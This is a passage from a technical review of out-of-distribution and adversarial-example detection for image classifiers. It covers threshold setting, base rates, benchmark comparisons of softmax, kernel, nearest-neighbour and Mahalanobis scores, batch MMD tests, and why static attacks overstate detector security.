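The training data are a poor substitute for held-out data in step 3. With a nearest-neighbour score, every training input is its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0. Posterior variance is also unusually low at the training inputs. A threshold based on these scores would be too low, so the detector would flag far more than 5% of new in-distribution inputs.

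The number of held-out inputs limits how strict the threshold can be. With 2,000 inputs and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate will typically be within about half a percentage point of the target. With a target of 0.1%, only two of the 2,000 inputs lie above the threshold, so the actual rate could easily be twice the target.

The held-out data also determine which inputs count as familiar. If a medical classifier should work on images from several hospitals, its held-out data should include images from each hospital, or the detector may flag every image from a new scanner. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want a model to handle such a shift or flag it.

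### The base rate

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share p of all inputs is OOD, the detector catches a share D of them, and its false alarm rate is F, then the share of flagged inputs that are OOD is

pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of in-distribution inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of these. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 in-distribution inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or about 2%, are OOD.

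With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the detector's flags are correct, but it misses more OOD inputs. If the in-distribution and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99, and lowering its false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the share of OOD inputs it catches from 95% to 58%. It then flags about 58 OOD inputs and 100 in-distribution ones, so 37% of its flags are correct, but it misses 42 OOD inputs instead of 5.

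FPR95 measures a detector's misses only at a false alarm rate of 5%. A team that can review one input in a thousand should measure misses at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or less, where two scores may rank differently than they do at 5%.

### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark that fixes the datasets for each task and sorts the OOD sets into near and far. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the near sets are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The far sets contain images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

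In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested softmax confidence and several feature-based scores on this benchmark. The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over the datasets in each group. The CIFAR results come from three ResNet-18 networks, and the ImageNet results come from a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The last column shows a Mahalanobis score on normalised features, corrected by the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

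| Training data | OOD sets | Softmax confidence | Kernel PCA | Nearest neighbours | Relative Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.735 | 0.802 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.822 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.754 | 0.534 | 0.670 | 0.793 |
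| ImageNet | Far | 0.859 | 0.795 | 0.872 | 0.918 |

On CIFAR-10, all three feature-based scores beat softmax confidence. Kernel PCA had an average FPR95 of 28.4% over all six OOD sets, compared with 37.0% for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, kernel PCA was the best of the four scores on far inputs and clearly the worst on near ones. On ImageNet, it did worse than softmax confidence on both near and far inputs, with an average FPR95 of 69.2% compared with 59.6%. Its AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.444, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

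The weakness on near inputs may arise because an unseen class often shares most of its features with a known one. Its features then lie close to the training data, while the classifier may still split its probability between two similar classes. However, the relative Mahalanobis score did better than softmax confidence on ImageNet's near sets, so the weakness does not affect every distance-based score.

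Pasarkar and Dieng compared these methods with their own score and selected the settings for kernel PCA using images of pure Gaussian noise. Softmax confidence has no settings to select, but kernel PCA needs a well-chosen length scale, and one chosen on noise may not separate one animal from another well. The results therefore show how kernel PCA performs when tuned automatically on noise, which may be well below its best. The comparison also includes no Gaussian process, so it does not directly test posterior variance.

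On ImageNet, the advantage of nearest neighbours over softmax confidence depends heavily on one OOD dataset, Textures. Over all five OOD datasets, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 53.3%, compared with 59.6% for softmax confidence. Without Textures, the averages were 59.8% and 59.7%. Textures includes close-ups of surfaces such as woven fabric that contain no object, so their features may differ clearly from those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The advantage will matter little if a deployed system is unlikely to receive such images.

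*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), which used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, also reports better results for softmax confidence on the near sets and for nearest neighbours on the far sets. On the near sets, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.760 and an FPR95 of 65.7%, against 0.711 and 70.9% for nearest neighbours. On the far sets, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.902 and an FPR95 of 34.1%, against 0.852 and 51.5% for softmax confidence. Most of that lead again came from Textures, and softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on iNaturalist.

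The comparison also depends on the network. Hassan et al. (2026), in *DAVIS*, averaged results over five OOD sets for three smaller ImageNet networks. Softmax confidence beat nearest neighbours on all three networks, with AUROCs of 0.825 against 0.747 for EfficientNet-B0, 0.827 against 0.717 for DenseNet-121 and 0.807 against 0.709 for MobileNet-V2. The energy score beat softmax confidence on DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 but did worse on EfficientNet-B0, with an AUROC of 0.756.

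### Kernel PCA in its authors' tests

Fang and colleagues report much better results for kernel PCA on ImageNet. They used four OOD sets, but only two of them, iNaturalist and Textures, are also in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. The other two, SUN and Places, contain photographs of scenes.

| Score | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ViT-B/16 AUROC | ViT-B/16 FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
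| Softmax confidence | 0.820 | 67.0% | 0.871 | 49.8% |
| Energy | 0.862 | 58.4% | 0.879 | 41.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 54.0% | 0.867 | 56.8% |
| Kernel PCA, random Fourier features | 0.875 | 48.6% | 0.873 | 51.3% |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström | 0.910 | 38.2% | 0.889 | 41.9% |

On the ResNet-50, the Nyström version beat softmax confidence on every OOD set. The version with random Fourier features got most of its lead from Textures, where its AUROC was 0.981, compared with 0.796 for softmax confidence, and it did slightly worse than softmax confidence on Places. On the transformer, kernel PCA had almost no advantage. The random Fourier version had a slightly higher FPR95 than softmax confidence, and the Nyström version did about as well as the energy score, which needs no stored training data.

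Fang and colleagues' results differ from Pasarkar and Dieng's partly because none of Fang and colleagues' OOD sets belongs to OpenOOD's near group. But the results also differ on iNaturalist. Kernel PCA reached an AUROC of at least 0.893 there in Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, but averaged 0.790 over Pasarkar and Dieng's three networks. The choice of length scale may explain some of this gap, since the Nyström version was especially sensitive to it in Fang and colleagues' tests.

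Fang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and five OOD sets, agree with the OpenOOD comparison. The Nyström version had an AUROC of 0.953 and an FPR95 of 25.7%, compared with 0.942 and 30.8% for nearest neighbours, 0.931 and 38.0% for energy, and 0.909 and 57.7% for softmax confidence.

### Small training sets

Kernel scores might be especially useful when training data are scarce, because the network's confidence may then be unreliable. Raina and Schmah studied this setting but did not test a Gaussian process or any other kernel score. The closest equivalent they tested was the distance to the nearest training examples in logit space, which they compared with softmax entropy and with the entropy of a Bayesian network's predictions, averaged over 500 samples of its weights.

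The handwritten-digit networks were LeNet-5s trained from scratch, and the CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s initialized with ImageNet weights. Each cell gives the average AUROC and FPR95 over four OOD datasets. Raina and Schmah treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 figures aren't comparable with the others in this section.

| Training images | Softmax entropy | Nearest neighbours | Bayesian entropy |
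| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 digits | 0.468 / 92.7% | 0.860 / 44.7% | 0.858 / 45.7% |
| 1,000 digits | 0.733 / 73.7% | 0.854 / 43.7% | 0.918 / 29.7% |
| 5,000 digits | 0.794 / 65.0% | 0.922 / 26.5% | 0.956 / 17.0% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.905 / 33.9% | 0.818 / 42.3% | 0.912 / 32.8% |

On digits, nearest neighbours did far better than softmax entropy from the same ordinary network. With 500 training images, softmax entropy did worse than guessing, mainly because it was lower for characters from other alphabets than for digits. On CIFAR-10, softmax entropy did better than nearest neighbours. Pretraining on ImageNet may be the reason, since it gives the network useful features before training on CIFAR-10, but the datasets and architectures also differ.

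Bayesian entropy did about as well as nearest neighbours in the test with 500 digits and better in the other three. A small training set alone is therefore not a reason to choose a distance-based score. Averaging over several plausible networks can fix much of what is wrong with softmax entropy, but it is slower. Raina and Schmah's Bayesian methods took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for scoring, compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for the ordinary ones.

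### The older CIFAR-10 results

The early evidence for DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU came largely from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, where the four methods had AUROCs between about 0.94 and 0.98. House numbers are an easy test. Ordinary softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.915 on them in Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, which used smaller networks, and SNGP did clearly worse on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers. The early results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods detect near OOD inputs, on which current scores differ most.

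### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because an input can have unusual features without coming from a different source. A similar objection applies to softmax-based scores, which measure only whether the classifier is unsure of the label, since it can also be unsure about inputs from the same source as its training data.

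Their experiments show both kinds of score failing. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs as OOD inputs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Softmax-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for separating images of unseen classes from ambiguous in-distribution images, which were ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply. These scores were close to chance on striped textures, because the networks were as confident about the textures as about familiar images.

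To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both in-distribution and OOD features to tell them apart. Even when trained on OOD examples, it could not fully separate ImageNet from images of similar unseen classes. Its AUROC stayed below 0.95 for a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

The other errors come from measuring distance along the wrong feature directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for detecting a particular OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

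A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why even a perfect model of the training data may not give the best score. Suppose the in-distribution and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. Ranking inputs by the true in-distribution density amounts to ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing this rule requires knowing in advance that the OOD inputs lie to the right. If they are centred at −2 instead, its AUROC falls to 0.08, while the density still gives 0.86.

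Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty as a score, because it shrinks as training data accumulate. They fitted a Bayesian output layer to features of airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary output layer. This criticism applies to models with a fixed number of weights, including a Gaussian process approximated with random Fourier features. An exact Gaussian process with an RBF kernel is much less affected far from the data. Even with a million training examples that have identical features, its variance is still 0.9999 at a distance of three length scales from them.

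Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, accepts the objection and adds that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. A test on scanned documents had used memos as the OOD class, although both the network's training data and the detector's reference data contained memos. The AUROC was 0.555 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.634 for nearest neighbours. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, these rose to 0.937 and 0.924. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found the warning sign of such a leak in only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and attributes it to the difficulty of that pair. This mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the benchmark results above.

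The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a score can be useful without directly measuring whether an input is OOD, provided that what it measures is closely enough related to this for the inputs that matter. The AUROCs above 0.9 on many far datasets show that unusual features often indicate a different source. The objection is much stronger for near inputs, where a network may never have learned the relevant difference. A developer can test this by training a linear classifier to separate in-distribution features from those of a plausible OOD set. If even that classifier fails, the network needs better features.

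### How tuning on OOD data inflates the results

A classifier trained on examples from one OOD dataset can also seem better at detecting OOD inputs than it is, because it may learn to recognise that dataset instead of unfamiliar inputs in general. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect by fitting each score twice, once on half of an OOD dataset and once on the other OOD datasets in the benchmark. They tested both versions on the remaining half of the first dataset and call the difference in AUROC the inflation.

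| Fitted score | ImageNet: same dataset | ImageNet: other datasets | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing fitted on OOD data | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Linear combination of 13 distance measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear classifier on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

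The figures are averages over 11 networks for ImageNet and six architectures for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier on all features seemed to be the best detector by a wide margin when it had been trained on the test dataset, but on a dataset it had not been trained on, it was worse than the score that used no OOD data.

These results are also relevant to Li and colleagues' linear classifier, which they trained and tested on the same OOD dataset. Part of the gap between that classifier and an ordinary detector is due to training on data from the test dataset, which a general-purpose detector cannot have in advance.

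Lee and Kang derive the inflation for linear scores. Rescale the features so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction, and let Δ be the vector from the average in-distribution input to the average input of the test OOD set. A score fitted on that set points along Δ and separates the two groups by ‖Δ‖. A score fitted on other OOD sets points along their average displacement, at an angle θ to Δ, and separates the groups by only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is

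‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ)

If ‖Δ‖ is 2 and θ is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 2 to 1. For bell-shaped distributions, this lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. The derivation assumes that both groups have the same covariance, but its predictions correlated at 0.975 with the losses that Lee and Kang measured on ImageNet.

The inflation in AUROC tends to be large when a score can be fitted to the known classes that an OOD dataset resembles. Lee and Kang showed this with the list of an input's distances to all the class means. Fitting 13 weights to projections of the list inflated the ImageNet AUROC by 11.5 percentage points. The inflation was 2.3 points when they first sorted the distances, which hides the class each one belongs to.

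Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not measurably inflate results on either benchmark. A kernel's length scale is also a single constant, so choosing it on a separate OOD dataset may be similarly safe, although Lee and Kang did not test a length scale. Picking the value that does best on the test sets is riskier, as is fitting many weights to them. A simple safeguard is to leave out one OOD dataset at a time, choose the settings on the rest, and report the result on the one left out.

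### Which score to use

Softmax confidence is the sensible starting point because it adds almost no computation, has no length scale to tune and does not need the training data. It is also a reasonable choice if the main concern is unseen classes that resemble known ones, since it often matched or beat kernel PCA and nearest neighbours on such inputs. A kernel score needs to outperform it on OOD sets that were not used to tune the kernel score.

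That advantage is most likely when unfamiliar inputs differ plainly from the training data, as with textures or images from the wrong kind of sensor. A kernel score is also preferable when familiar inputs are often ambiguous and the system should still accept them. If storage or speed rules out nearest neighbours, kernel PCA is a compact alternative. The relative Mahalanobis score was more reliable than either on ImageNet. But in Pasarkar and Dieng's tests with a ResNet-50, it took 65 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the network, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for a score based on softmax probabilities.

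Using both kinds of information can help. Pasarkar and Dieng multiplied the kernel PCA score by GEN, a score computed from the largest softmax probabilities. The product had a higher average AUROC than either score alone on all three benchmarks:

| Training data | Kernel PCA | GEN | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet | 0.690 | 0.854 | 0.859 |

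Combining the two scores gave a small gain over the better one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence and found an improvement on textures for some networks, but no clear advantage on iNaturalist or near-OOD images. It is therefore worth testing a combined score against each of its component scores before adopting it.

Keeping the scores separate lets the system respond differently to each. If softmax confidence is low but the kernel score indicates a familiar input, the system can offer the two or three most likely labels. If the kernel score is high, it can withhold the label and send the input to a person. False alarms from both thresholds count toward one limit. Setting each threshold to a 2.5% false-alarm rate keeps the combined rate at or below 5%. If many inputs trigger both flags, the developer can loosen the thresholds until the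 combined rate on held-out data reaches 5%.

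## Detecting adversarial examples made without regard to the detector

OOD benchmarks use images that nobody made to fool the classifier. To make an adversarial example, many attacks start from a correctly labelled image x and search for the perturbation δ that gives

the largest loss L(f(x + δ), c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where c is the correct label and ε is the perturbation budget. The loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to c. In a static attack, this search involves only the classifier. No term refers to the detector, so nothing keeps the altered input's features close to the training data.

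This is why a kernel score might catch the attack. To change the label, the features must cross a decision boundary, and much of the space beyond that boundary may contain no training data. Suppose that a network has a single feature z and two training inputs from different classes, at 0 and 4. The kernel is an RBF with l = 1, σ² is 0.01, and the classifier gives the class at 4 a probability of 1 / [1 + exp(−2(z − 2))]. An attacker takes an input at 0 and pushes its feature upwards:

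| Where the attack ends | Softmax confidence | Posterior variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (original input) | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 2.1, just past the boundary | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 4, on the other class's training input | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 8, far beyond it | 0.99999 | 1.00 |

Both scores flag an attack that stops just past the boundary, but only the variance flags one that moves the feature beyond the other class. Neither score flags an attack that moves the feature to 4.

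### The experiments of 2017

Most early experiments used a few standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount.

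Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined two scores. The first was a kernel density estimate on the features of the last hidden layer, using only training images from the predicted class. If an attack makes the network call a cat a dog, the cat's features therefore have to resemble those of real dogs to get a high density. The second score came from dropout, which switches off random units in the network. Feinman and colleagues ran each image through the network 50 times with different units off and measured the variance of the outputs, which earlier work had linked to an approximate Gaussian process. A logistic regression then combined the two scores. Its AUROCs were:

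| Data | FGSM | BIM, stopped at the boundary | BIM, continued past it | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| House numbers | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 |

The two versions of BIM show why the scores complement each other. On CIFAR-10, the version that stopped at the decision boundary raised dropout uncertainty for 83% of images and lowered the density for 76%. The version that continued past it raised dropout uncertainty for only 4% of images but lowered the density for 99%. The second version produced stable predictions in a region with little training data.

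The non-adversarial images in this test included copies with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the detector was not simply reacting to any disturbance. However, Feinman and colleagues trained the logistic regression on adversarial examples from the same attacks they used for testing, so the table doesn't show how well the combination would detect a new attack.

In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) asked whether a Gaussian process makes a network harder to fool. They replaced the softmax layer with a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and trained the whole model together. Later work on feature collapse used this model, the GPDNN, as a baseline. On handwritten digits, FGSM increased the GPDNN's error rate much more slowly than an ordinary network's. The GPDNN also did better when both models were given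 examples made against the ordinary network, but a deeper ordinary network did about as well. The entropy of the GPDNN's predictions rose towards that of a uniform distribution over the classes as the perturbation grew, which is useful for a detector.

The Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example against the GPDNN for 381 of 1,000 digits and 207 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas it never failed against the ordinary networks. But Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings, and because the GPDNN has no logits, they had to reconstruct equivalent values from its probabilities. A better-tuned attack might have succeeded more often.

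They also suggest that FGSM did badly on digits because it takes a single straight step, and when the decision boundary is curved, a step that lowers the probability of the correct class may not lead to another class. FGSM was more effective on CIFAR-10, where they describe both models as very fragile. These experiments measured how hard the model was to fool and did not set a threshold for rejecting inputs.

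Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, did set one. They trained Gaussian process classifiers with an RBF kernel directly on the inputs of four two-class tasks. Their rule rejected an input if the mean or variance of the process's output, before its conversion to a probability, lay outside a 95% interval for ordinary inputs. The table shows the share of inputs rejected when the attacks targeted an ordinary neural network:

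| Task | Ordinary inputs | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | Carlini–Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam or legitimate email | 8.1% | 5.9% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Malicious or harmless PDF files | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |

These figures include altered inputs that the Gaussian process still classified correctly. The result for PDF files is therefore less alarming, because the process classified at least 95% of the altered files correctly. On digits 3 and 8, however, the Carlini–Wagner examples reduced its accuracy from 94.4% to 54.4%, and the rule rejected none of them.

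The Carlini–Wagner attack in this table minimises Euclidean distance, which the RBF kernel also uses. Grosse and colleagues suspected a connection, and the geometry of the posterior variance supports this. For a regression process with a prior variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation is a distance in the kernel's own space. Moving an input by a distance r moves its counterpart in that space by at most r/l, where l is the kernel's length scale, so the standard deviation also changes by at most r/l. A perturbation of a tenth of a length scale can therefore change it by at most 0.1. With a kernel on network features, r is the distance that the features move, which can be large even when the pixels change little.

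Detection may have failed on digits 3 and 8 for a different reason. The average size of the process's output was about 10⁻⁸ even for ordinary digits, which suggests that the length scale was too short for new digits to resemble any training example. If so, an attack could hardly make an input less similar to the training examples.

### Why strong attacks can raise softmax confidence

The loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, keeps rising after the predicted label has changed. With two classes, it is 0.69 at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, and 4.61 when p = 0.01. An attack that uses its whole budget to increase the loss therefore tends to end with high confidence in a wrong label, even if the attacker never considered a confidence threshold. BIM does this if it continues past the boundary, as does projected gradient descent (PGD), which is BIM from a random starting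 point.

Minimising the perturbation tends to leave an adversarial example close to the decision boundary. In Bradshaw and colleagues' test on digits, the ordinary network gave the correct label a geometric mean probability of 0.49 on successful Carlini–Wagner examples. Softmax confidence detects such near ties well. But an attacker can easily produce more confident errors by changing a setting in the attack to require a larger lead for the wrong class.

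Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested both kinds of attack. They also introduced a score called MACS, which checks whether the network's intermediate layers agree with its final label:

1. At each chosen layer, reduce the activations to the directions that most affect the layer's output.
2. Assign the result to clusters fitted on training data, with a degree of membership in each.
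3. Use the training labels in those clusters to estimate a probability for each class.
4. Put the estimates from all the layers side by side to form a map.
5. Compare the map with the typical map for the predicted class, using cosine similarity, and flag the input if the similarity is low.

MACS is best at detecting disagreement between layers, as when an image resembles a cat in most layers and a dog in the last few. It is not a Gaussian process, and it does not directly measure distance from the training data. The cluster memberships always add up to 1, so an input far from every cluster can still belong almost entirely to one of them.

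The tests used two networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100: VGG16, a convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16. The budget was 8/255, which for BIM and PGD means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 8. DeepFool, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, looks for a small perturbation that just crosses the boundary. Capelli and colleagues counted only attacks that changed a correct label to a wrong one. The table gives AUROCs:

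| Network | Attack | Softmax confidence | MACS | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | BIM | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| VGG16 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| VGG16 | DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | BIM | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | PGD | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
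| ViT-B/16 | DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Softmax confidence was excellent on two of the four attacks but close to chance on BIM and PGD, where MACS was much better. On VGG16, the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance in the last hidden layer, was close to chance or worse on all four attacks. Capelli and colleagues argue that methods based on intermediate activations are more robust by design, but this result shows that using features is not enough.

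MACS would also be less useful at a practical threshold than its AUROCs suggest. When the threshold accepted 95% of correctly classified images, MACS missed 73% of successful PGD attacks on VGG16 and 53% on ViT-B/16, compared with 85% and 71% for softmax confidence. PGD succeeded on 95% of the images that VGG16 had classified correctly and 89% of those that ViT-B/16 had. Multiplying the success rates by the miss rates, an attacker would get a wrong label past MACS for about 69% of these images on VGG16 and 47% on ViT-B/16, compared with 81% and 63% for softmax confidence.

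### Testing a batch instead of one input

A detector can also test whether a batch of inputs, taken together, differs from ordinary data. This is easier because individual variation averages out. Suppose a score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for clean inputs and 0.5 for adversarial ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector that scores one input at a time catches 13% of the adversarial inputs. The average score of 50 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a detector using this average catches 97% of fully adversarial batches. If only ten of the 50 inputs are adversarial, the average shifts by 0.1, and the detector catches about 17% of such batches.

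A kernel two-sample test compares more than an average score. It asks whether two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, and usually measures the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent clean inputs, y and y′ are independent inputs from the source of the batch, and E denotes an average. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. MMD² is the squared distance between the two groups' mean vectors in the kernel's feature space.

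A permutation test sets the threshold:

1. Calculate MMD² between a reference set of clean inputs and the batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, split them into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate MMD² again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and flag the batch if its original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

If the batch is clean, shuffling makes no systematic difference, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%. This bound does not depend on the attack, but it requires the reference set and clean batches to come from the same source.

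In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied such a test to raw inputs with an RBF kernel. On handwritten digits, the test flagged a batch of 50 FGSM examples in all 200 trials, but it needed 100 examples for JSMA. It failed to detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image, even with 500 examples. Grosse and colleagues stress that the test cannot judge a single input, since one example gives too little information about the distribution it came from.

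*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) repeated the earlier, successful experiment with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the maximum mean discrepancy test failed even with 10,000 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced the failure to how earlier researchers had used the test. The test detected attacks once they replaced the RBF kernel with a deep kernel, chosen to maximise the detection rate, and used a resampling method that allows for dependence between adversarial examples.

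The MMD-based test still needed fairly large batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because MMD compares the means of the two groups in the kernel's space, while attacks often change how widely the features spread. With a suitable kernel and enough data, MMD detects any difference between distributions, but it may miss a change in spread when the batch is small. USAD therefore uses two other statistics.

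The first statistic, the variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between the spreads of the batch and the clean reference set. With an RBF kernel, a group's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between its members' features. If the average similarities are 0.4 and 0.6, the spreads are 0.6 and 0.4 and the discrepancy is 0.04.

For the second statistic, USAD adds random noise to each input several times and measures how its features vary. It then uses MMD to compare this variation in the batch with that in the reference set. Adversarial examples often lie close to a decision boundary, so their features may be less stable under noise. USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for their correlation on clean data, and sets the threshold with a permutation test.

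Zhou and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the share of batches flagged at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, with Gao and colleagues' test in the first row.

| Test | 10 adversarial inputs | 50 adversarial inputs | 10 adversarial and 40 clean inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD on network features | 29% | 83% | 5% |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 78% |
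| Response to noise | 49% | 100% | 7% |
| USAD, both statistics | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Against this attack, the variance discrepancy alone did as well as USAD on fully adversarial batches and much better on mixed ones. MMD flagged the mixed batches no more often than it would flag clean ones. USAD's second statistic is more useful against adaptive attacks.

These detection rates cannot be compared with the single-input AUROCs for MACS or softmax confidence, because some of the improvement comes from using a batch. A batch test also does not identify which inputs are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the inputs by how much each contributes to the statistic, but their false alarm guarantee applies only to the whole batch. Harmless changes in the data can also trigger the test.

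### Why detecting a static attack says little about security

A detection rate for PGD depends on where PGD happens to move the features. An attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget and needs only one that changes the label and passes the threshold. In the one-feature example, the variance is 1.00 if the attack ends at 8, but an attacker who stops at 4 gets the same wrong label with a variance of 0.01. Detecting a static attack is therefore only weak evidence for a detector, but failing to detect one is strong evidence against it, because a real attacker could use that attack.

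Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, showed how little extra effort it can take to avoid suspicion. They attacked Gaussian process classifiers by looking for the smallest perturbation that met two conditions:

confidence in the wrong label > 0.95, and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The second condition uses the Gaussian process's uncertainty, so this is not a static attack on it. The search produced a wrong label for every input, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948. Removing the second condition barely changed the average perturbation size, which went from 0.030 to 0.029 on digits 3 and 8, stayed at 0.053 on digits 1 and 9, and went from 0.008 to 0.006 on spam.

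Grosse and colleagues then gave the same examples to Bayesian neural networks, whose uncertainty had not been used in the search. These networks also misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. When the networks misclassified ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples, however, their uncertainty was generally high, so a test using only those examples would have made uncertainty look like a good detector.

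The paper concludes that such measures cannot serve as a defence. This conclusion is broader than its evidence, which comes from two-class tasks and Gaussian processes trained on 750 examples. But the results do show that an attacker may not need access to the detector's uncertainty score, because attacking a substitute model can be enough. Keeping the detector secret may therefore offer little protection.

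## Testing the detector against attacks aimed at it

An adaptive attack looks for a perturbation that defeats the classifier and the detector together. Let f be the classifier, u the uncertainty score and t the threshold above which the detector flags an input. The system fails on an image x with correct label c if any perturbation δ satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ c, u(x + δ) ≤ t and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Even if a test finds no such perturbation, a better search might, so measured robustness is only an upper limit on actual robustness.

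### What a fair test must specify

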